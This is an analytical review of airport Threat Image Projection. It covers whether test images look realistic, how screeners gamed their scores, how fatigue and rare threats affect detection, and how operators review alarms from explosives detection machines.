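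Airports could get most of the missing information from searches they already carry out. In 2005, Hofer and Schwaninger proposed that the system separately record cases in which a screener stops a bag and staff find a real threat in it. Those cases would count as hits, and the remaining alarms would count as false. An airport would need another category for bags stopped because of bottles or laptops, since these items aren't bombs but stopping the bags isn't a mistake. The system would also have to store how many bags each screener cleared. Some cleared bags might contain an undetected threat, but too few to change the false alarm rate much.

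## Whether the images look real, and how screeners respond to being scored

A TIP score is good evidence of how well a screener detects real bombs only if the fictional ones look real. Screeners at one European airport judged about a third of their own test images unrealistic. At an Italian airport, where guards could lose part of their pay for a low score, they started pressing the button to report a threat for almost everything.

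### What makes an image look wrong

Riz à Porta and colleagues began their 2022 study by interviewing nine screeners with 3 to 22 years of experience. They let each screener describe odd-looking test images freely, then asked about a list of flaws the software might produce. Five of the nine had seen threats in unnatural positions, though four of those five mentioned it only when asked.

The researchers distinguish two kinds of positioning flaw. In a placement flaw, the threat seems to pass through another object, as when the software put a bomb through the solid heel of a shoe. In an alignment flaw, the threat lies at an angle that doesn't fit its surroundings. In one example, a laptop, a watch and a belt were lined up with the sides of the tray, but the bomb lay askew.

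Four screeners had a different complaint, that even a flawless image could show a scene no attacker would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

Few of them mentioned colour, size or sharpness. Some features that seemed odd were accurate. For example, a machine gun can look too big in an X-ray image because real machine guns are big. All nine said that nothing outside the image, such as a noise from the computer or a short delay, revealed that it was a test.

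### How often it happens

Another 51 screeners then rated 600 test images from 14 machines at their airport, half from winter and half from summer because the contents of bags change with the season. Screeners there had found 88 per cent of test images during ordinary work, so a random sample would have contained few misses. The researchers therefore drew a quarter of the sample from misses and corrected the results for this. At least 12 screeners rated each image on a scale from 1 to 7, and a problem counted as present if their average rounded to 5 or more.

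| Problem | All test images | Threat in a bag | Threat on loose items in a tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement flaw | 17% | 3% | 37% |
| Alignment flaw | 15% | 6% | 25% |
| Either flaw | 24% | 7% | 45% |
| Implausible scene | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| Any of these | 34% | 8% | 65% |

Bags do so much better because an X-ray image often doesn't show which of two overlapping objects is on top. A bomb that overlaps a shoe in a full suitcase may be underneath it. A tray with a jacket and some keys has few places where a threat would look natural or could be hidden. Fuller, more cluttered bags also had fewer problems than other bags.

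The paper reports that 42 per cent of the images were on bags and 58 per cent on trays, but these shares are probably reversed. With them, the bottom row would average 41 per cent, not 34. Swapping them gives 32 per cent, which is closer. Riz à Porta and colleagues also counted 60 per cent on bags when they reused the images in 2025.

The screeners largely agreed about position and implausible scenes, but hardly at all about colour or distortion. They rarely see real bombs, so they may not know when the colour of a fictional one is wrong. But they had just spent an hour learning about the flaws and had no time pressure, so they probably noticed more than they would at work. When asked simply whether the threat looked artificial, they said it did for only 14 per cent of the images, which may be closer to what a screener notices in a few seconds at the belt.

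### What a recognisable test does to the score

A screener who notices a bomb because it lies askew gets the same hit as one who recognises the bomb. Suppose two screeners can each recognise 80 per cent of bombs, and one has also learned to spot bad alignment. If 15 per cent of test images have that flaw and this screener catches all of them, the score becomes

0.85 × 80 + 0.15 × 100 = 83 per cent

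The extra three points would not help a screener find a neatly packed bomb. An implausible scene distorts the score differently. A screener who reports the gun on the purse has usually recognised a gun, which is the right skill applied to an easy case. Such images make everyone's hit rate too high, but the ranking of screeners may still be correct.

It would be worse if screeners changed how they search. They get feedback on every test image but hardly ever on a real threat, so if looking for odd angles earns hits, they may start doing that instead of looking for weapons, perhaps without realising it. Their TIP scores would then be high even though they were bad at detecting a real attacker's weapon.

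The 2025 study makes this less worrying. Riz à Porta and colleagues showed the 600 images to 83 other screeners, mixed with three times as many harmless ones. Misaligned threats were easier to find, but placement flaws made no measurable difference. The researchers suggest that viewers notice a tilted object before working out what it is, but must tell a bomb from a heel before they can see that one runs through the other. They estimate that straightening a typical misaligned threat would raise its miss rate by 6.5 percentage points. The effect on the overall hit rate is small because most images are not misaligned.

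According to the study, screeners who relied on bad alignment alone would find about one threat in six, not 88 per cent. This rules out only the possibility that screeners relied entirely on such flaws. Some could still use them as an extra aid, and if a few did so much more than their colleagues, the ranking of screeners would be less accurate even though the average barely changed. The study averaged the responses to each image across about 20 screeners, so it could not identify such screeners.

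In 2022, Riz à Porta and colleagues concluded that TIP still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images looked realistic. That proportion is weak support by itself, because the remaining third could affect scores a little or a lot. The small effect measured in 2025 and the link between TIP scores and covert test results are better support. Together they justify using TIP to compare screeners, but not to estimate the share of real bombs found.

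Two of the three researchers also work for CASRA, which used its *Science & Security* (2018) to promote its own tool for analysing TIP results and updating image libraries. Nothing in the studies looks slanted, and the finding that a third of the images are unrealistic is unlikely to help promote TIP. Still, it would be useful for a group with no stake in TIP to repeat the work at another airport.

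### Recognising tests at an Italian checkpoint

Rating images in a quiet room reveals little about what screeners do with them during a shift. *Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2017) reports on 13 months of ethnographic fieldwork, beginning in April 2013, at a medium-sized airport in northern Italy. The airport had more than 100 guards, employed by a private company. Bassetti watched them at work, recorded 35.5 hours of video of bag screening, and later interviewed 24 guards and 14 police officers.

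Some guards recognised a test because they remembered the image. On some monitors, the edges of the fictional item were slightly brighter or darker than they should have been. In other cases, the item did not suit the bag or the passenger who seemed to own it. Bassetti does not report how often each happened.

One guard who had just caught a test image wondered aloud whether it showed "Three balls?" A colleague came over, recognised "the three balls" and said they had once fooled him too. When Bassetti asked what the objects were, the guard guessed that they might be bombs, and neither guard pursued the question. So a screener can score a hit without knowing what the threat is. This guard might still have stopped three real grenades, because they would look just as strange in a passenger's bag as they did in the test. Bassetti infers that the guards were learning to detect tests more than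 to identify objects. Their conversations are consistent with this, but nobody tested them on threats they had never seen.

The guards also showed each other new images, which spreads knowledge of the library faster than any guard could acquire it alone. This airport's library held 6,000 images, and the supplier replaced it every six months. If 100 guards each saw 50 randomly selected test images a month, together they would see more than half of the library in the first month, while each guard alone would see less than 1 per cent. Not every image would reach every guard, but limiting how often one guard sees an image does not stop colleagues from describing it.

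Guards also helped each other more directly. If they noticed a test on a neighbour's monitor, they could tip the neighbour off, and the system would credit the hit to whoever had logged in. This makes the score a poorer measure of the individual, but the same habit is valuable when the object is a real knife. Bassetti (2021), in *The tacit dimension of expertise*, describes screeners calling on colleagues with only a minimal request, because both can see the screen and each expects the other to know what matters. Banning such help would make individual scores more accurate but would probably make the checkpoint less safe.

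### Penalties, a fuel voucher and a new habit

In September 2013 the company responsible for the Italian airport's X-ray equipment installed a new image library. The old one had contained mostly guns, bomb parts and other dangerous things. The new one added nail files, bottles over 100 ml, and small bottles that passengers could carry but had to take out for separate screening. Real bags often contain these items, so a guard who saw a bottle could not tell whether it was a test.

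That autumn the security company began punishing guards whose monthly hit rate was below 80 per cent. They received a formal letter and had to work unpaid extra hours, give up part of their wages, or both. The three guards with the highest scores got a €50 fuel voucher. Two companies had made the two changes without coordinating them.

Some guards resisted by keeping their own records or photographing images they thought unfair, including a "Swiss card" that they said was not even prohibited. Others showed their letters around, so a low score stopped being an embarrassment. Guards also complained that the monthly rate did not account for how long each of them had spent at the screen. This objection was fair, because bad luck affects a guard's rate more when it is based on fewer tests. The dispute went to the labour inspectorate, and the company eventually dropped the punishments. After that,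 guards with low scores got a letter and two extra hours of computer training.

By then the guards had found a simpler defence. They pressed the TIP button for nearly every container that went through the machine, apart from trays that held only shoes or a laptop. Consider a guard who recognises 70 per cent of the test images and presses the button for nine out of ten of the others:

70 + 0.9 × 30 = 97 per cent

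The guard is now far above the 80 per cent threshold without recognising any more threats. The only consequence of pressing for the guard is a yellow message that the software had added nothing, though the belt stops each time and the queue grows.

These guards did this openly, and unlike the American operators who changed the TIP settings in 1999, they needed no password. Their colleagues and superiors had once seen frequent false reports as a sign of inexperience, but the security company's local manager now accepted and sometimes encouraged them. He had to answer to his own superiors for the guards' scores, so he had little reason to object.

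Bassetti observed the pressing and the longer queues, but the effect on security is less certain. One guard feared that someone busy wondering whether a packet of sweets was a test would "forget the knife". The guards thought that pressing for everything reduced this risk, because they no longer had to decide which ordinary objects might be fictional. Either belief could be right, but nobody measured how many real threats they found before and after.

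The new library and the punishments arrived together, so it is also hard to say which caused the habit. One guard still pressed "in any case" in November 2014, after the punishments had ended. The confusing library alone may have kept the habit going, or the guards may still have worried about their scores, which counted at their requalification every three years.

Buser and colleagues say that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their TIP results, citing Bassetti's fieldwork and a 2021 article by G. Di Cato in the magazine *Transport Security International*. They do not estimate how many airports do this. Compulsory retraining is more common. According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners at many airports who miss a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an image test before screening again. Retraining is a milder penalty than a pay cut, but it creates the same temptation.

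### Better images and what they cost

An airport can check its images and retire the bad ones. With FTIs, however, someone has to check the images after merging, because flaws in an item's position arise only when the software merges it with a passenger's bag. The 51 screeners in the 2022 study spent about 200 working hours rating 600 images, while the airport that Buser and colleagues studied produced about 300,000 a year. An airport could not check every image this way, but it could check a sample, or review the tests behind a low score before acting on it.

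Hit rates are an easier way to decide which images to retire, but a high hit rate can mean either that an item looks fake or that screeners have learned to recognise it. Replacing images more often makes scores harder to compare over time, and the Italian case suggests that new images can be worse than familiar ones if they show items many passengers carry.

Another remedy is to project more threats into bags and fewer onto trays. In the 2025 study, only 6 per cent of test images with at least moderately complex contents had a positioning flaw, compared with 24 per cent of all images. The TIP software would need to recognise such contents. One method estimates clutter from the fine detail in the image and opacity from the share of dark pixels, but its developers built it for one type of X-ray machine, so each airport would have to calibrate it.

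Some tests must still appear on trays, or screeners may stop looking at trays carefully. Scores would also fall. A drop of 10 percentage points, the effect of leaving out the simplest bags, would take an average of 88 per cent down to 78, below the Italian company's threshold of 80, without any screener getting worse at the job. An airport that makes its images more realistic must therefore reset its pass mark at the same time.

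Experts can check whole-bag images (CTIs) beforehand to avoid badly positioned threat items, but these images suit only screeners who cannot see the real bags. Someone has to prepare a large library of them and keep the luggage up to date. CTIs also give screeners more to remember and pass on to colleagues, because the whole suitcase looks the same every time.

Newer scanners may allow a better compromise. They record a bag from several angles or in three dimensions, so software could look for an empty space that the threat would fit into. But Riz à Porta and colleagues tested only single-angle images, and a bomb that looks natural from above might appear to float when seen from another angle.

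## What screeners miss, and whether adding test images changes it

Screeners at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied missed 12 per cent of their test images at work. Some misses depend on the image, since a knife is hard to recognise end-on or under a laptop. Others depend on the screener's pace and on how rarely threats appear. TIP makes screeners see threats more often, so it may change the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

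### Threats that are hard to see

*The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance* (Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues, 2008) analysed 16,329 TIP results from about 700 screeners at a large European airport. It also reports a classroom test of 200 screeners at five European sites, in which each of 1,024 bags appeared once with a threat and once without.

| Feature | Effect on the hit rate in TIP records (w) | Correlation with d′ in the classroom test |
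|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the threat as shown | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Overlap with other objects | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Dark areas that X-rays barely penetrate | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Size of the bag | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.07 |
| Clutter | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |

The measure w is zero if easy and difficult images have the same hit rate, and statisticians usually call 0.1 a small effect. The airport's hit rates are secret, but if the average was 88 per cent, a w of 0.12 would mean that the hit rates for the groups of images typically differed from that average by about 4 percentage points. The difference would be about 2.4 points for overlap and about 1 point for dark areas. The classroom correlations look much larger partly because d′ is calculated from many decisions, which averages out most of the luck.

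The top row confirms that some pictures of threats are consistently harder than others, but it does not separate the effect of the angle from that of the object, because the researchers defined a threat's difficulty in the TIP records as the rate at which screeners missed that item from that angle. The classroom test separated the two by showing each item in an easy and a difficult view. In that test, overlap had the largest effect, followed by the type of threat, the complexity of the bag and then the angle. The angle hardly mattered for bombs, presumably because home-made bombs have no standard shape.

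Overlap is a particular problem in X-ray images because of how the machine colours them. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* that the colour of each spot depends on the average atomic number of everything the beam has passed through. Food and most explosives appear orange, metal appears blue, and anything in between appears green. An explosive under a metal object may therefore appear green, which screeners have reason to treat as less suspicious. Newer 3D scanners let screeners rotate the image and zoom in, and Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues (2025) describe a major shift towards these machines in *Time on Task Effects During Interactive Visual Search*.

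The result for clutter is hard to reconcile with Riz à Porta and colleagues' later finding that leaving out the simplest bags lowers the hit rate by about 10 percentage points. Schwaninger and colleagues wondered whether their formula measured clutter properly. In the classroom test, a combined measure of clutter and dark areas had a large effect once they separated it from the other features, so bag complexity probably matters.

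Hours of computer training correlated with detection in the classroom test at 0.63, slightly more strongly than overlap did. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 10 to 20 hours was associated with as much improvement as going from 20 to 40. Training seemed to help most with bombs and awkward angles. But the researchers did not assign the hours at random, so some of the link may come from experience on the job.

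In an eye-tracking experiment that Donnelly and colleagues describe, practice made people better at recognising the target when they looked at it, but their eyes landed on it no more often than before. Some of the improvement applied only to the pictures they had practised on, which supports the worry that screeners partly learn the TIP library.

### Twenty minutes at the screen

Under EU law, cabin baggage screeners should normally stop looking at images after 20 minutes and do something else for at least ten. An expert whom Buser consulted said the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, in which people watch for a simple signal. After 15 to 20 minutes, they often find fewer signals, raise more false alarms and react more slowly, which suggests a real loss of ability. Baggage screening differs because the screener has to make a decision about every bag, and a moment's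 distraction need not mean a miss.

In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (2016), Meuter and Lacherez studied the question using TIP results from an international airport. They divided the sessions, which lasted up to 30 minutes, into faster and slower ones at the median pace of 5.4 images a minute. According to Buser's summary, the hit rate fell by 2 percentage points over time in the faster sessions and did not fall in the slower ones. CASRA reports that the decline began after ten minutes, well within the EU limit. The researchers could not measure false alarms, so the screeners may have been recognising fewer threats or merely stopping fewer bags.

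Other studies support the second explanation. Ghylin, Drury and colleagues (2007), in *Temporal effects in a security inspection task*, had certified screeners inspect images for four hours. Hits and false alarms both fell between the first hour and the fourth, but the screeners' ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones stayed the same. In a one-hour experiment with 71 professional screeners, Buser found no decline in detection. Screeners who took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes did as well as those who worked straight through, and reported less stress.

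That experiment made possible a four-month trial at an airport, which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) describe in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*. In a room away from the checkpoint, 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to 20 minutes. The analysis covered 1,170 of the longer group's sessions, with about 250,000 images and just over 6,000 tests. The hit rate stayed stable over time at a slow or average pace but fell at a fast one. Screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags to be searched as a session went on.

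Buser's thesis gives the coefficient for the combination of time on task and pace as plus 0.140, but a minus sign is probably missing. A positive coefficient would mean that the decline occurred at a slow pace, and the text describes the opposite. With the sign corrected, and assuming the usual model for yes-or-no results, one extra standard deviation of time on task would lower the hit rate from 88 per cent to about 86 per cent for a screener working one standard deviation faster than average. That is close to the drop Meuter and Lacherez found. Differences between screeners accounted for 9.9 per cent of the variance in hits, compared with 1.8 per cent for time on task, pace, time of day and stage of the trial together.

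The trial is weak evidence about compulsory hour-long sessions, because screeners could stop whenever they felt tired. On average they stopped after 35 minutes, and they said continuing became difficult at about 39 minutes. Buser suggests that regulators consider extending the limit to 30 or 40 minutes. This seems reasonable for quiet remote rooms, but both field studies suggest that the pace of images matters at least as much as the length of the session. The EU limit is 20 minutes whether a screener sees 80 images in that time or 160.

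### Why rare threats are easy to miss

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of inspected items that contain a target. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search pictures somewhat like X-rayed bags. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did, as Fleck and Mitroff (2007) recount in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Wolfe's team proposed that people who keep answering "no" correctly begin to give up each search sooner.

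Professional training does not prevent this. Wolfe and colleagues found the effect again in 2013 among newly trained airport screeners. Chen and Howe (2016) review that study and several others of professionals in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The 71 screeners in Buser's experiment also had a lower hit rate when one image in eight contained a threat than when one in two did. Their false alarm rate was lower too, which suggests that they were more reluctant to report a threat.

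Most of the evidence points to such reluctance, not to a loss of ability. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became less willing to report them by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from harmless items changed by an average of 0.13, which could easily be chance. The true shift in willingness may be somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible results were unavailable.

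A screener's miss rate can quadruple without any change in ability. The miss rates below are those of the 2005 experiment, and the false alarm rates are invented to show a case in which d′ stays the same:

threats common: 93 per cent hits, 15 per cent false alarms, d′ = 1.48 − (−1.04) = 2.5

threats rare: 70 per cent hits, 2.4 per cent false alarms, d′ = 0.52 − (−1.98) = 2.5

In the second case, the screener needs more evidence before stopping a bag. More frequent threats might reverse that, but that would also lead to more searches.

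Some misses in these experiments were slips. Fleck and Mitroff had 20 adults look for tools among other objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer. Those who could not correct it missed 10 per cent of the tools at 50 per cent prevalence, 19 per cent at 10 per cent and 31 per cent at 2 per cent. Those who could missed 4, 10 and 10 per cent. Many people had evidently seen the tool just as they pressed the wrong key out of habit. But according to Chen and Howe, the chance to correct an answer made little difference in later experiments with harder searches, and searching a packed suitcase is hard.

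### Is one test in fifty bags enough?

Buser describes TIP as the way airports counteract the prevalence effect. At an insertion rate of 2 per cent, 10,000 bags contain 200 test images and perhaps no real threat, so TIP raises the prevalence of threats from almost zero to 2 per cent. By laboratory standards, that is still low enough to be a problem. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed almost a third of the tools at 2 per cent prevalence, and most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues collected were between 2 and 5 per cent.

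Whether TIP helps therefore depends on how much worse screeners would perform at almost zero prevalence than at 2 per cent. Few experiments have tested prevalence below 1 per cent, and the results from higher levels can support opposite answers. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift in willingness grew by about 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point difference in prevalence. If that continued down to zero, the last two points would add only about 0.1 standard deviations, and switching TIP off would hardly matter.

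Fleck and Mitroff's miss rates suggest a steeper curve. Making targets five times rarer, from 50 to 10 per cent prevalence, added 9 percentage points to the miss rate, and another fivefold reduction, to 2 per cent, added 12. If two more fivefold reductions added 10 points each, people would miss about half of all targets at 0.08 per cent prevalence, and TIP would prevent a great many misses. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of searches to study prevalence this low, and they describe the search for exceedingly rare items as highly susceptible to error. That makes the steeper curve more plausible, but it does not show whether the curve applies to trained screeners.

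Another difficulty is that threats vary, so each particular one is still extremely rare even with TIP. If a library has 250 items and TIP shows one in 2 per cent of bags, each item appears about once in 12,500 bags. The benefit therefore depends on whether seeing one bomb prepares a screener for a different one.

An experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 gives some reason to think so. As Chen and Howe describe it, people looking for any tool found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle in 44 per cent of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1 per cent. Finding bottles all day is therefore unlikely to keep screeners ready for weapons, and test images of guns may do little to help them detect bombs. The evidence on tools is disputed, because *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives a different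 account of the same series of experiments, in which only short bursts of frequent targets improved the detection of rare ones.

### Experiments that added targets

In the burst experiment, people searched 1,000 bag images, 2 per cent of which contained a target. Ten bursts of 40 extra images interrupted the search. Half of these contained a target, and people learned after each one whether they had been right. They missed no larger a share of the targets in the main search than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell bags with targets from bags without them stayed about the same. When Wolfe's team tried a burst on airport screeners in 2013, the screeners became more willing to report threats, and their ability to tell the bags apart also improved.

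TIP is a much weaker treatment than the one in the 2007 experiment. About 16 per cent of all the images in that experiment, including the bursts, contained a target, which is eight times the share at a checkpoint with an insertion rate of 2 per cent. Chen and Howe also note that the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen images. At a busy checkpoint, that would be less than ten minutes.

Chen and Howe spread the extra targets through the whole session, as TIP does. They wanted to know whether one person with added targets could replace the two radiologists who independently read each mammogram in Victoria, Australia. Their volunteers looked for a faint letter T in visual noise and, in a second experiment, for fuzzy discs that resembled tumours. The added images raised target prevalence from 4 to 44 per cent. Volunteers knew these images were artificial and received feedback only on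 them.

In the first experiment, volunteers with added targets took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. They probably found more of the real targets but probably also raised more false alarms. The second experiment showed the same pattern, with no convincing gain in discrimination, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, and the comparison with double reading makes it hard to isolate the effect of the added targets. Still, the volunteers changed their behaviour even though they knew why the extra targets were there, so screeners' knowledge that TIP is running need not cancel its effect.

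Reaching 44 per cent took about seven artificial images for every ten ordinary ones, which no checkpoint could sustain. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Study Suggests Repetition of Rare Events Could Reduce Screening Mistakes* (2013) describes a study that used a more realistic number. In it, 108 people watched simulated security-camera video for two hours while counting and classifying hats. Those who saw two threats, such as someone brandishing a knife, missed about 45 per cent of them, while those who saw 25 threats missed 25 per cent. At 5.4 images a minute and an insertion rate of 2 per cent, a baggage screener would see about 13 test images in two hours.

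This is the most encouraging result for TIP, but the participants had only half an hour of training and a distracting second task. The university's summary gives no false alarm rate, so the group that saw more threats may just have been more willing to call the police. The study also measured detection of the frequent events themselves, whereas TIP needs to improve detection of real weapons that are not in its image library.

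### The missing comparison

A direct test would compare the same kind of screeners with TIP on and off, but no published field study appears to have done this. Researchers have long been interested in the insertion rate, and *Job design factors impacting the performance of screening personnel* (Godwin, Menneer and Donnelly, 2009) discusses it. The two years that TIP was off in the United States after September 2001 are no substitute for a direct test, because so much else about screening changed at the same time.

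TIP scores can't show whether adding test images changes detection, because TIP produces no scores when it is off. An airport would have to switch TIP off on randomly chosen machines and measure detection with covert tests. Suppose screeners find 79 per cent of the covert test items with TIP on, as at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, and 69 per cent with it off. About 300 covert tests in each condition would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That airport ran about 600 usable tests of cabin baggage in two years. To detect a fall of 5 points, it would need about 1,100 tests in each condition. A regulator could combine results from several airports, though it might hesitate to turn off a safeguard. It could instead compare a low insertion rate with a high one.

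Airports could also use records they already have to check whether recent threats make screeners more willing to report the next one. If the software varies the gaps between tests at random, some tests come after 10 bags and others after 100. If the effect exists, the hit rate should be lower after the longer gaps. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis.

The missing comparison matters less for judging a screener on a machine where TIP is always on, because the screener inspects real bags and test images under the same conditions. It matters more when a manager applies the score to a machine without TIP, or when a regulator justifies the cost of TIP by its effect on vigilance. Screeners may also adapt slowly to a change in how often threats appear. Buser told participants how common the threats would be, but their false alarm rates still took about 20 minutes to settle. They seem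 to have adjusted to the threats they saw rather than to what they were told, so reminding screeners that a bomb could come at any time may do little.

### What screeners learn from the feedback

Feedback can make the prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in willingness to report a target was about one standard deviation larger when people received feedback after every image, though the margin of error runs from almost zero to nearly two standard deviations. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that a "no" was right, which probably strengthens the habit of saying no. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who checked identity documents, also found no support for feedback as a remedy.

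This finding does not directly apply to TIP, which gives feedback on misses but not on the thousands of correct clearances. Caruso and colleagues describe two experiments in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them more willing to report targets. TIP could have a similar effect even without exaggerating misses.

The messages about false alarms may have the opposite effect, making screeners more reluctant to press the button. In the example of 10,000 bags, a screener who finds 85 per cent of the tests and presses the button for 3 per cent of the other bags gets 170 messages about hits, 30 about misses and 294 saying that the image contained no fictional threat. Most of the messages therefore follow an unnecessary alarm. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger at a checkpoint.

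CASRA argues that immediate feedback and more frequent threats keep screeners motivated and attentive. Knowing that they are being scored could have some of the same effect. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites evidence that people who are observed change their criterion to avoid mistakes. If being observed keeps screeners alert, a much lower insertion rate might work just as well, although it would take far longer to produce a usable score. Scoring can also push the criterion too far, as it did with the Italian guards who pressed the button for almost everything to avoid mistakes.

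The most dangerous lesson screeners could learn from TIP is that "no test" means "no bomb", a risk Buser and colleagues warned of in their study of TIP scores. Experience supports this conclusion, because a screener may see thousands of fictional bombs over a career and never a real one. Every search after a "no test" message then finds something harmless, such as a radio or a bottle. But the same message would appear if somebody brought a real bomb.

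Screeners can know what the message means and still relax when they read it, so it is safest if only someone who has looked inside the bag can decide that it is harmless. Airports could check for this in covert tests by recording what happens after the screener presses the button. If the screener spots the dummy bomb, reads the message and lets the bag go, the test would count as a miss for the checkpoint, but the TIP records would show only a false alarm.

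## Screeners who review a machine's alarm

When an explosives detection system (EDS) raises an alarm, a screener has to decide whether to clear the bag. This is the job in airport security closest to reviewing an AI system's decisions. The screener can miss a bomb in two new ways, by dismissing a correct alarm or by trusting the machine when it fails to raise one.

### What the operator adds

In 1996 the FAA was preparing to test TIP on the CTX 5000, an earlier version of the machine that auditors inspected in 1999. The CTX screened checked bags with X-rays and computed tomography (CT), which shows the inside of a bag slice by slice. If the software found nothing suspicious, the bag went on without anyone looking at it. If the software found a possible explosive, the operator saw the images with the suspicious region outlined and data such as its density and mass, then marked the bag as clear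 or suspect.

The machine could find explosives only by raising false alarms on many harmless bags, far more than staff could search by hand, as Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, explained. The operator's main job was to dismiss the false alarms. Because operators never saw the bags that the machine had passed, they could not find a bomb that it had missed:

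system hit rate = machine's hit rate × share of true alarms the operator confirms

system false alarm rate = machine's false alarm rate × share of false alarms the operator confirms

Suppose the machine raises an alarm on 90 per cent of bombs and 20 per cent of harmless bags, and the operator confirms 80 per cent of the true alarms and 10 per cent of the false ones. Together they stop 72 per cent of bombs and 2 per cent of harmless bags. The operator prevents nine out of ten searches of harmless bags but lets through a fifth of the bombs that the machine found. An operator who confirmed the same share of true and false alarms would do no better than chance, so the FAA's most basic test was whether operators confirmed a larger share of true alarms than of false ones.

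The operator's score also depends on the machine. An operator will tend to score higher with a machine that raises alarms only on obvious bombs than with a more sensitive one, which also presents harder cases. Cormier and Fobes therefore called these rates "machine contingent".

### The FAA's test plan

Cormier and Fobes wanted to know whether TIP would keep operators' performance steady over a shift and over several weeks, whether it would delay baggage, and whether supervisors could use it to monitor individuals. They planned a pilot with four operators in San Francisco, then a main test with 10 to 15 newly trained operators in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila.

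The new operators would first work for at least eight hours without TIP. They would then take an offline test of 30 alarms, half of them true, on the CTX while it was not processing baggage. Next, they would see five test images a day among the real bags for about two weeks. After a second offline test, TIP would continue at two images a day for two months.

All the test images were ready-made pictures of whole bags (CTIs) with the machine's alarm already attached. The evaluation needed 150 images of bombs and 54 of harmless bags that had set off a false alarm. Including harmless bags was a good idea because, if every test image contains a bomb, an operator who can recognise a test doesn't need to recognise the bomb. More harmless images would have worked better, since about four in five of the test images shown during ordinary work contained bombs.

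Cormier and Fobes also planned to compare how operators treated false alarms on test images and on real bags. If operators reported the test images more often, something was probably giving the tests away. In the pilot, they would also show operators eight images from the first week of testing mixed with eight new ones, to find out whether people still recognised an image after three weeks.

The rest of the design was weaker. It had no comparison group working without TIP, and new operators might have improved or got worse without it. The study counted TIP as effective if operators did at least about as well in the second offline test as in the first. Each offline test had only 15 true alarms, so an operator who would confirm 80 per cent of them in the long run would typically score between about 70 and 90 per cent, which is far too imprecise to rank individuals.

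The final report was due in May 1997. It is unclear whether the FAA published it. Stefani cited no results from the evaluation when she discussed TIP on the CTX before Congress in March 2000.

### Correct alarms, cleared bags

Stefani (2000), in *Aviation Security, Federal Aviation Administration*, told lawmakers that CTX operators had failed a significant number of recent FAA tests with test bags. In most of the failures, the machine had raised an alarm and the operator had cleared the bag without a search. An audit in July 1999 had found similar problems. In many cases, operators did not look for the object that had set off the alarm, or did not identify it.

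Neither source gives a failure rate, so they don't show how much the operators reduced detection. But the FAA used physical bags, so flaws in projected images cannot explain the results. TIP on the CTX was also well suited to catching this kind of mistake, since its test images arrived with an alarm. In 1999, however, the auditors had just found that operators could change the settings, so nobody could rely on the scores.

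Stefani suspected that lack of practice was part of the problem. In the last quarter of 1999, 44 of the 75 CTX machines in use averaged fewer than 225 bags a day, though each could screen 225 in an hour. Airlines had to screen only the bags of passengers selected by a profiling system or by a few simple checks. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had warned that screeners' skills often deteriorate without practice, particularly their skill at resolving alarms.

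This is plausible, but nobody had tested it. The FAA had agreed to study how many bags a day operators needed to stay proficient and to report by the end of fiscal 1999, but it had not done the study by March 2000. Poor initial training could also have caused the same failures.

More bags might not have helped much either. Cormier and Fobes expected operators to become less willing to confirm alarms over time, because nearly every alarm they confirmed would turn out to be false and might have unpleasant consequences for them. Operators of busy machines get more practice, but mostly in dismissing alarms. Test images give practice in confirming them, but the quiet machines showed few. At one test per 100 bags, a machine with 225 bags a day shows about two tests a day, shared among everyone who works on it, whereas Cormier and Fobes had planned five a day.

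### When people stop believing the alarm

Psychologists call the tendency to ignore alarms after many false ones the cry-wolf effect. It depends largely on the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true:

positive predictive value = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 airport screeners in a simulated cabin baggage task. Unlike the CTX operators, cabin screeners look at every image, and the machine marks suspicious areas on some of them. Different groups worked with machines of different quality. The alarms helped little when screeners could already find the bombs easily, but a machine that was good at telling explosives from harmless material helped a lot when the bombs were harder to find.

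The screeners followed alarms less often when a smaller share of them were true. When the machine raised false alarms on 20 per cent of harmless bags and only 30 per cent of its alarms were true, they ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. The researchers recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond when more than half of the alarms are false.

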